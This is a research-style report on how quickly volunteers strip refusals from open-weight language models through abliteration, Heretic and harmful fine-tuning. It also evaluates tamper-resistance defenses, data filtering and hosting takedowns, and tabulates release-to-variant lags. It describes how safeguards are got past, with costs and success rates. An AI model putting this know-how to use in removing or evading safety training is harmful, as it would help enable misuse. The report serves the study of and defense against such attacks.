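Lin's team also reports that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of the models as violations, but this probably misreads the "not for all audiences" label on which the figure is based. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* shows that uploaders can add the label themselves, and that it produces a warning which visitors can click through. A labeled model may therefore have been labeled by an uploader who wanted to warn visitors.

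In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly advertised for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) summarizes Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the case, published in Transformer on 11 November. Other models by the same person stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. This suggests that Hugging Face objected to the advertised purpose and not to the missing refusals. If so, a maker could avoid removal by writing a blander description.

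Transformer also found more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" on the site in July. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, thought Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy, though he accepted that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, didn't think the benefits outweighed the risks. Arditi, whose research had led to abliteration, wanted a compromise that let people customize a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. That would suit users who object to a particular refusal, but a host could hardly enforce it without testing each model.

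### What removal achieves once copies exist

Taking down a model's original page prevents new downloads from that page and breaks programs that fetch the model from it, but doesn't affect copies under other names. To remove those copies too, a host would have to find an average of about nine more repositories for each huihui-ai model. Takedowns could work much better for an obscure model that nobody has copied.

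Removing an account that makes copies doesn't remove the originals. Triangle104's profile and copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but the originals belonged to other accounts, so anyone could compress them again. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the profile and copies. It says copies of the account's work survive elsewhere, but doesn't count them.

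10a Labs argues that acting against a few large copying accounts would affect availability more than acting against the models' makers. The 52% figure supports that in the short run. But compressing a model is routine and automated, and Lin's team notes that makers of uncensored copies have used a conversion service on Hugging Face. Other accounts could probably replace the missing copies quickly if people wanted them.

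Hugging Face also has no control over other hosts. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other platforms. The Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope held most of them. Lin's team told all the platforms about its findings, and two of the smaller ones, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

Image models provide a precedent for banned models remaining available elsewhere. When the hosting site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Volunteers built a website where people could look up a deleted model and find its new address.

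Removing models still makes them less convenient to get, and the GitHub data suggest that convenience matters. If Ollama dropped the Dolphin models, existing copies would keep working and a determined user could find another source within minutes. But a developer who had chosen Dolphin only because it took one command to install might well use an ordinary model instead.

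## Developers' attempts to make removal slower

Researchers have tried three ways of slowing the removal of safety behavior. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals survive later fine-tuning. Training that spreads refusal across many internal features is meant to defeat abliteration. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data limits the dangerous information an altered model can provide, but doesn't protect refusals. Filtering has the most convincing results so far. There is no record of a major release using either of the other two methods, or of any defense delaying a refusal-free variant.

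### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model to stay safe after an attack, whereas ordinary safety training rewards it for refusing in its released form. The developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, measures how unsafe the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the model is safer after such fine-tuning. If this works, anyone who retrains the released model needs more training or more data before it complies with harmful requests.

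Simulating a new attack for every adjustment takes so much compute that developers can run only short attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, a method that needs less compute. It runs one long simulated attack, records the total change δ that the attack makes to the weights θ, and reuses δ for many adjustments. Each adjustment reduces α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ), where L is low when the model gives the desired safe answers. The first term covers the attacked model, the second covers the released one, and α sets the balance between them.

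The researchers tested PATCHER on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using fine-tuning that could change every weight. After training on one harmful dataset, the protected model complied with 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model without special protection. After training on a different dataset, it complied with 71.4%, compared with 76.1%. The second result matters more because an attacker can choose the dataset. The model protected with TAR complied more often than the one without special protection in both cases, at 91.2% and 97.0%.

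Defenses generally perform better in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues note that papers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps (updates to the weights). In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse "unlearning", a related method meant to suppress dangerous knowledge after training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about TAR and about SEAM, a defense designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

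### TamperBench

The broadest outside test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI. The researchers altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless text to training on harmful examples. For each pairing of model and method, they searched automatically for the settings that most damaged the model's safety. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

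An altered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. The rule mattered because Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximized harmfulness alone.

All 21 models could be altered. The most harmful version of each scored above 0.74, and the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defenses reached 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral 7B Instruct started at 0.64, so it had much less safety behavior to lose than the others.

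Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, a loss that a developer competing on benchmarks would be unlikely to accept. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

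Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models. TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, yet the models were still easy to alter.

The defenses did better against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A tuned version of one defense, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove refusals. After the full-strength attack, scores were still at least 0.82 with every version of the defenses tested this way.

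The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. This is a slight overstatement, since five were researchers' modified copies of one Llama and none had more than 8 billion parameters. But a smaller test suggests that greater size wouldn't have helped. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 after harmful fine-tuning, and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93.

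TamperBench measures how harmful a model can become, not how long the tampering takes. A defense could fail this test and still delay a volunteer by a few days of trial and error.

### Spreading refusal beyond one direction

Abliteration depends on finding a single direction that accounts for most of a model's refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* that this direction is easy to find because refusals are short and nearly identical. They trained three small chat models to give longer answers to harmful requests, with a neutral overview of the subject, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. The training set had 4,289 harmful requests with such answers and 5,711 ordinary examples.

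They then abliterated each model, choosing the direction whose removal reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

| Model | Refusals after editing, original | Refusals after editing, defended | MMLU before and after the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5, 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6, 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9, 59.6 |

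The loss of knowledge is small. The longer refusals may be a bigger drawback, because Llama 2-Chat's users had complained about being lectured. A developer who adopted this defense might make people more eager to remove it.

Another approach makes the refusal direction harder to estimate. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a direction separates harmful from harmless requests by dividing the squared gap between the two groups' averages by the sum of their variances. In the earlier two-number example, harmful requests averaged 5 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 0. If each group has a variance of 1, the separation is 5² / (1 + 1) = 12.5. Training that narrows the gap to 1 reduces the separation to 0.5, so the estimated direction barely distinguishes the groups. The training also rewards the model for continuing to refuse, which forces refusal to depend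 on something else. In the researchers' own comparison of seven defenses on eight models, their method had the best average score.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests produce a strong decoy signal in a direction unrelated to refusal. Someone who tries to locate and remove the refusal direction then mostly finds and removes the decoy. Adding the decoy takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for defenses that require training.

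Muhamed and colleagues compared their method with six others on Llama 3 8B Instruct. For four of those six, the table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after each kind of attack. The last column shows the share of XSTest's safe but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered before any attack.

| Defense | Plain abliteration | Heretic | Adaptive attacker, worst case | Safe prompts answered |
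|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | Not given | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | Not given | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoy | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

All the defenses did well against plain abliteration, the only attack tested against longer refusals. LAT and ReFAT barely slowed Heretic. Against an attacker who adapted to the defense, even the best defense let through more than half of the harmful requests. The decoy method's figure for adaptive attacks comes from a version with more varied decoys.

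RepBend held Heretic's success rate to 1.3%, but it lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.1 to 64.4. On Mistral 7B with RepBend, even plain abliteration still succeeded 81.0% of the time. Truong (2026) also found that results varied between models in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, which tests a method that disguises the refusal signal. The method gave Llama 3 8B a modest improvement with little loss of capability. It helped Gemma 2 9B more, but lowered that model's score on school math problems from 56.2% to 33.6%.

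Truong points out that a developer has to apply such a defense before the first release, because anyone with the unprotected weights can edit those instead. The same problem arises when a developer publishes an unprotected base model alongside a hardened chat model.

These defenses also don't protect against fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues assume the attacker does no fine-tuning, and Brugere and colleagues treat it as a separate threat. TamperBench included versions of Llama 3 hardened with Circuit Breakers, LAT and ReFAT, and fine-tuning broke all three. A model that fully resisted abliteration would stop many of Heretic's newer users, who may have no training data or experience with fine-tuning, but it would do less to delay the first variant, because experienced volunteers could retrain the model instead, as they did with Llama 3.

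### Filtering the training data

Developers filter training data to limit what people can get from a model once its refusals are gone. The leading experiment is reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full dataset and others on a version without text related to biological threats.

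The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. In the two-stage version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped that check and dropped everything flagged, about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those in the final phase. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

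The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate dangerous knowledge. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The UK AI Security Institute describes filtering as over ten times more effective against such fine-tuning than defenses added after training.

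The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour, and someone who can run a hundred training steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting good training text. The dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. The need for such text could delay an attacker for months, while a defense that only adds training steps might delay one by an afternoon.

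Filtering also protects the base model, which the other two approaches leave exposed if they cover only the chat model. But it has a serious gap, because the filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A model with web search could therefore recover some of what the filter had removed. Adding Circuit Breakers helped, but combining fine-tuning with such passages defeated every defense the researchers tried. They note that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model.

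The experiment used small base models, not capable assistants, and covered only one subject. OpenAI's filtering had no visible effect on gpt-oss's biology scores, so Casper and colleagues conclude that the filter's details may matter a great deal. They also doubt whether filtering can separate attack from defense in cybersecurity, where both require much the same knowledge. This limitation matters because GLM-5.3's hacking skills caused the most alarm in 2026.

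Filtering also does not make refusals more durable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it can remove precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not a general willingness to comply. An uncensored version of a well-filtered model could therefore still appear on release day, even if filtering had made that version much less dangerous.

### Whether any major release has used these defenses

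Filtering is the only one of the three approaches that major developers have reported trying. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have said they were investigating it but have published little about their methods or how well they worked. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the clearest example. Volunteers still edited the 20B model almost immediately, as expected, because filtering isn't meant to protect refusals.

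Z.ai hasn't said whether its safety work on GLM-5.3 included tamper-resistant training. If it did, the training helped little, given how soon an altered copy appeared.

Developers may have used other defenses without announcing them, and they rarely publish the tests that would show whether a defense worked. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. Developers have good reason to hold back on defenses, both because defenses reduce a model's ability and because the ones against abliteration that reduce it least date only from 2026. Researchers have tested these newer defenses mainly on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

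### Microsoft's Phi models

Sokhansanj suggested that Phi models were harder to alter in practice, because their share of uncensored repositories shrank. No one has suggested this about any other model family.

Low demand is a simpler explanation for the decline. The figures count only published variants, so they leave out failed attempts, and Phi's share could have fallen because people were making many more Qwen and Gemma variants. Volunteers could edit an earlier Phi, since failspy abliterated Phi-3 in 2024. Brugere and colleagues later chose Phi-4 as one of the eight models to protect against abliteration, which would be an odd choice if they thought it was already resistant.

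Neither point rules out better safeguards in some later version. A proper test would apply the same removal method to Phi and to other models of similar size, then compare their refusals and remaining ability. Both explanations could also be partly right. If a model knows little about forbidden subjects, people have less reason to uncensor it, and its developer could mistake their lack of interest for a successful defense.

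## The lag compared across releases since 2023

Since Llama 2, someone has usually published a refusal-free variant within two or three days of a major open-weight release, so the time to the first variant has hardly changed. The delay for very large models seems to have shrunk, though, and removing refusals now takes much less skill. The table lists the earliest variant on record for 16 releases.

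| Release | Weights published | First variant found | Days | Starting weights | Method | Evidence for the variant's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7B, 19 July | 1 | Unclear | Retraining | Catalogue date; comment on 21 July |
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | 7B, 28 September | 1 | Base | Training | Repository date; copy made the same day |
| Mixtral | 8 December 2023 | 46.7B, by 12 December | 4 at most | Probably base | Training | Date of a compressed copy |
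| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8B, 20 April | 2 | Instruct | Retraining | Catalogue date, perhaps slightly early |
| Qwen2 | 7 June 2024 | 72B, 7 June | 0 | Base | Training | Hosting page; makers almost certainly had early access |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8B, 26 July | 3 | Instruct | Retraining | Catalogue date |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | 7B, 19 September | 0 | Instruct | Editing | Catalogue date |
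| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | 70B, 11 December | 5 | Instruct | Editing | Catalogue date |
| R1 distilled models | 20 January 2025 | 14B and 32B, 22 January | 2 | Distilled models | Editing | Catalogue dates |
| QwQ-32B | 5 March 2025 | 32B, 7 March | 2 | Reasoning model | Editing | Catalogue date |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 27B, 16 March | 4 | Instruct | Editing | Catalogue date; comment around 18 March |
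| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 109B, by 11 July | 97 at most | Instruct | Editing | Last update of a compressed copy |
| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | 8B, 30 April | 1 | Instruct | Editing | Catalogue date |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 20B, 6 August | 1 | Instruct | Editing | Creation date; copy made the next day |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion, by 2 August | 6 at most | Instruct | Editing | Page online on 2 August; refusals untested |
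| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | 753B, 29 August | About 1 | Instruct | Not stated | The maker's own date |

### Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Kimi K3

A list of well-known uncensored models tends to overrepresent releases that volunteers altered quickly. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 are a partial check on this bias, because both were major releases regardless of how quickly anyone modified them. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Scout* gives both release dates.

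Gemma 3 fits the general pattern. Featherless' *mlabonne/gemma-3-27b-it-abliterated* dates an edited version of the largest Gemma 3 model to 16 March 2025, four days after release. Around 18 March, a user of a compressed copy reported that it worked and answered most sexual requests (YesIamKurt, in *Great work !*). Featherless' *huihui-ai/gemma-3-27b-it-abliterated* dates huihui-ai's version to 31 March, so anyone who found only that version would have put the lag at 19 days.

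Llama 4 fits the pattern less well. The earliest dated trace of an edited version is a compressed copy of Scout, the smaller of the two Llama 4 models, which Hugging Face shows as last updated on 11 July 2025, 97 days after release. The copy's name includes "v2", so there was presumably an earlier version, and the true lag could be far shorter. It was probably longer than a day or two, though, because around June a user was still asking for an edited Scout on a volunteer's Hugging Face discussion page. Scout has 109 billion parameters, too many for most home computers, and Llama 4 had a muted reception among hobbyists.

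Kimi K3 offers a check on whether model size affects the lag. Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and an edited copy, Uniboshi's *Kimi K3 Abliterated V1*, was online by 2 August, six days later. According to the maker's description, preserved in 0xpwdz's *Kimi K3 Abliterated*, the edit removed over 98% of the safeguards. That number appears to come from a table of changes to the weights, not from a test of how often the model refuses, so it is still unknown how much of Kimi K3's safety behavior survived.

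### First variants of any kind

Mistral 7B and Mixtral had so little safety training to remove that any test for a trend should exclude them. Among the other releases, the median lag was 1.5 days for the four from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. For the ten from Qwen2.5 onward, the median was between one and two days, depending on the true lags for Llama 4 and Kimi K3.

The Qwen2 figure is unusual because the team that made the variant almost certainly had the weights before the public did. Measuring instead from the release to the first edited Qwen2 instruct model gives four days and raises the early median to 2.5 days. Even then, the apparent improvement is only about a day, and lags calculated from dates without times can be off by that much.

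The lag shows no trend among models of similar size either. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the lags in order of release were 1 day for Llama 2, 2 for Llama 3, 7 for Qwen2, 3 for Llama 3.1, 0 for Qwen2.5, 9 for the distilled R1 and 1 for Qwen3. Models of this size are the easiest to modify at home, and 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored repositories in its survey held models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

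### Variants made from the instruct model

The lag to a variant of the instruct model better measures how long safety training lasts, but the comparison has no starting point because the date of the first public variant of Llama 2-Chat is unknown. If Luna was a variant of Llama 2-Chat, the lag was about a day. Otherwise, the earliest firm evidence of removal is the research published in October 2023.

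The record is better from Llama 3 onward. Undi95 retrained the 8B instruct model within about two days of its release in April 2024, so later volunteers could shorten the lag by a day or so at most.

Counting only edited models gives a much clearer drop, from 13 days for Llama 3 to four for Qwen2 and about zero for Qwen2.5. But volunteers could not edit Llama 3 until researchers made the method public, a delay that could happen only once. Since September 2024, the lags have moved up and down between zero and five days for the releases with a firm date.

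### The largest models

The change looks larger for large models. For each one, usually the largest in its family, the table gives the number of days between its release and the first published variant. The table lists variants made from base weights separately from those made by altering a safety-trained model.

| Model | Days, from base weights | Days, from instruct weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16 | Unknown |
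| Llama 3 70B | 6 at most | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21–24 | Up to about eight months |
| Gemma 3 27B | None on record | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, 671B | None on record | About three months at most |
| gpt-oss-120b | Base model not published | 104 at most |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | None on record | 6 at most |
| GLM-5.3, 753B | None on record | About 1 |

In 2023, volunteers took 16 days to produce an uncensored 70B model, and they avoided Meta's safety training by starting from the base weights. Three years later, someone altered a safety-trained model more than ten times as large in roughly a day. Volunteers had better software by then and could rent the necessary hardware.

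Most of the long lags from 2024 and 2025 are only upper limits, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2026 may reflect better records. People were watching GLM-5.3 closely for this kind of misuse.

Large models also attract less interest. On the same discussion page where a user asked about Scout, the account erichartford asked around June 2025 for a 235B version, presumably of Qwen3, which Qwen had released at the end of April. If this was Eric Hartford, one of the most experienced people in the field evidently didn't know of an edited version of the model more than a month after its release.

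Difficulty is sometimes part of the explanation. In *Kimi-K2.5 Abliteration Research*, hamsaOmar reports that the approach huihui-ai had used successfully on Kimi K2 failed on Kimi K2.5. This is a reason to be cautious about the untested Kimi K3 edit. A search by name would still have counted hamsaOmar's repository as a success, because its address ends in "abliterated".

Where removal does work, a model's size seems to offer little protection. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that altered 14B models sometimes complied with as many unsafe requests as altered 70B ones. Size mostly limits who can do the removal, and more people can do it for Kimi K3 than its parameter count suggests, because Moonshot AI published the model in a compressed format. Its files take up 1.56 TB, less than a third of their size at 16 bits per parameter.

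### Ability, skill and money

The strictest measure is the lag between a model's release and the publication of a variant that has been tested and found both compliant and capable. There are too few such dates to show a trend. The best example is Zhao and Dong's version of gpt-oss-20b, which was public within 26 days of the model's release. They tested it for both refusals and ability, but most other early variants have been tested for only one of these or neither.

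The available benchmarks suggest that volunteers' edits were already preserving models' ability in 2024. mlabonne compared Llama 3.1 8B with an edited version on five tests, and the scores changed by −1.7 to +2.4 points. In 2026, azanip reported in *matter-llama-gguf* that an edited Llama 4 Scout scored 80.40% on MMLU, compared with 80.47% before the edit. Neither gave a refusal rate, so a light edit may have preserved ability by leaving many refusals in place.

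Makers also have a reason to overstate their results. According to dreamfast's *reaper-abliteration analysis*, the account HauhauCS had 22 uncensored models that together were downloaded over five million times a month. Each model's page claimed no refusals in 465 requests and "zero capability loss", a claim that dreamfast disputes.

Another measure of quality is how quickly makers replaced a rough first attempt. A second edited version of Llama 3 8B existed by 12 May 2024, 24 days after Meta's release, according to the upload history of mradermacher's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v2-GGUF*. For Qwen2.5 7B, huihui-ai's second version is dated three days after the release, and mradermacher's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2-i1-GGUF* shows compressed copies two days after that. But the second edited version of gpt-oss-20b took 53 days. How quickly makers revised their work seems to depend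 on how dissatisfied they were with the first version, so these intervals don't show a steady trend.

Retraining a 70B model to remove its refusals cost under $200 in 2023 and under $2.50 in 2024, although only the 2023 figure included making the training data. By 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.3, was much larger, and Anthropic estimated that removing its refusals would cost even an experienced team about $1,200. That was more than in the earlier years, but still affordable for a small group.

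The fall in the skill required is better documented, most visibly by the *Financial Times* journalists who altered Llama 3.3 themselves. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper, in an article reprinted in *The Irish Times*, that the work had once taken a more informed and persistent person but was now "much easier for the average person". Repeat use also suggests that less skill is needed, as 10a Labs found that people who used Heretic published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on filtered data.

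The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still expected many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. That is probably true, but those users can download a version that someone else has already stripped of them. Heretic's author told the *Financial Times* that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times.

### What could create or hide a trend

Growth in the number of hobbyists can shorten the lag even if nobody works faster. Suppose each hobbyist has a 1% chance of publishing a variant on the day of a release, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n hobbyists does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39% for 50 hobbyists and over 99% for 500. The number of people making these models probably grew a lot, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* recorded a roughly twentyfold rise in monthly output over two years.

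A variant can appear sooner because volunteers work faster or because there are more of them. The cause makes no difference to a developer, but it matters when using the lag to judge safety training. With more volunteers, one of them may finish sooner even if the model is no easier to alter than its predecessors.

One way to control for differences between publishers is to follow the same one across models. Orenguteng took five days to publish a version of Llama 3 8B and three days for Llama 3.1 8B. huihui-ai took zero days for Qwen2.5 7B, 19 for Gemma 3 27B, 38 for Qwen3 32B, and then one for gpt-oss-20b. These uneven lags fit an account choosing which models to work on rather than one gradually getting faster.

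A variant from 2023 has had three years to disappear, while one from August 2026 has had only a few months. Missing repositories should therefore lengthen the measured lags for older releases more than for newer ones, giving the false impression that stripping has become faster. The short lags measured for 2023 are more convincing because they are short despite this bias.

Popularity can distort the trend too. People edit popular small models quickly, and the table has several such Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. If it had more large, unpopular models like Llama 4 Scout, the later lags would look longer. The 2023 entries include no unpopular releases.

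Weidmann's figure of 90 minutes for Gemma 4 is not comparable with the dates in the table, because it measures the time until the edit was finished, while the table shows when modified models were published. Nobody recorded when the makers of the 2023 variants first had a working copy, so their lags can't be calculated by Weidmann's definition. By that definition, the lag for gpt-oss-120b was negative, because OpenAI had made a version without refusals before it released the model.

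### Whether the lag has shrunk

The strongest argument that the lag has shrunk comes from the largest models. Volunteers took more than two weeks each to produce an uncensored Llama 2 70B in 2023 and to edit Llama 3 70B in 2024, but about a day to alter GLM-5.3 and at most six days to edit Kimi K3. On this view, the early lags for small models were short because those models were easy to handle, and large models have since lost most of the protection their size gave them.

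The claim that the lag was always short depends on counting the first variant of any kind and, from Llama 3 onward, on counting variants of the instruct model. Sung took about two days with Llama 2's base weights, and Undi95 took about as long with Llama 3's safety-trained weights. Neither needed Heretic. The long waits for bigger models had more to do with hardware, software and interest than with the strength of the safety training, since 45 minutes of training was enough to strip the safety behavior from Llama 3 70B.

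The second case is stronger as an account of safety training, which has never been shown to delay a practiced volunteer for more than a few days once the tools were ready. The first case is probably right about the largest models, but it depends heavily on two releases from the summer of 2026. The maker supplied the date for one, and the other has no test of refusals. Neither case supports the idea that the lag has fallen steadily from year to year.

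### The data that would settle it

A proper study would fix its list of releases in advance, using a rule such as every instruct model above a certain number of downloads, so that neglected models counted as well as famous ones. It would record, to the minute, when the official weights and each variant's weight files became public. Times this precise are sometimes already available. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Open Weights Are Live. The Proliferation Debate Just Got Concrete*, puts Moonshot AI's upload at 15:00 UTC. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* collected creation times through Hugging Face's API and published its code and data. But a repository can be created before its files are uploaded, so researchers would need to check new pages every few minutes. They would also need to keep a record of any pages that later disappeared.

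They would then test the original model and every candidate on the same harmful requests and benchmarks. Abliterlitics comes closest to this, because its comparison of Gemma 4 12B variants included the original model and ran 13 benchmark tasks on every version. *Gemma 4 E4B*, by DreamFast, applies the same design to 23 versions of a smaller model, chosen for popularity and recency. That selection is sensible for helping people pick a model, but it can easily leave out the first version published, which determines the lag.

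The study would also need many more releases. If lags typically differ from the average by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the lag gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ln 3 / ln 2)², or about 40 releases from each of the two periods. The comparison here has four from the first year and ten from the next two. Researchers can't now collect minute-by-minute records for 2023, but they could start with the next release and find out whether the lag is still falling for the largest models.
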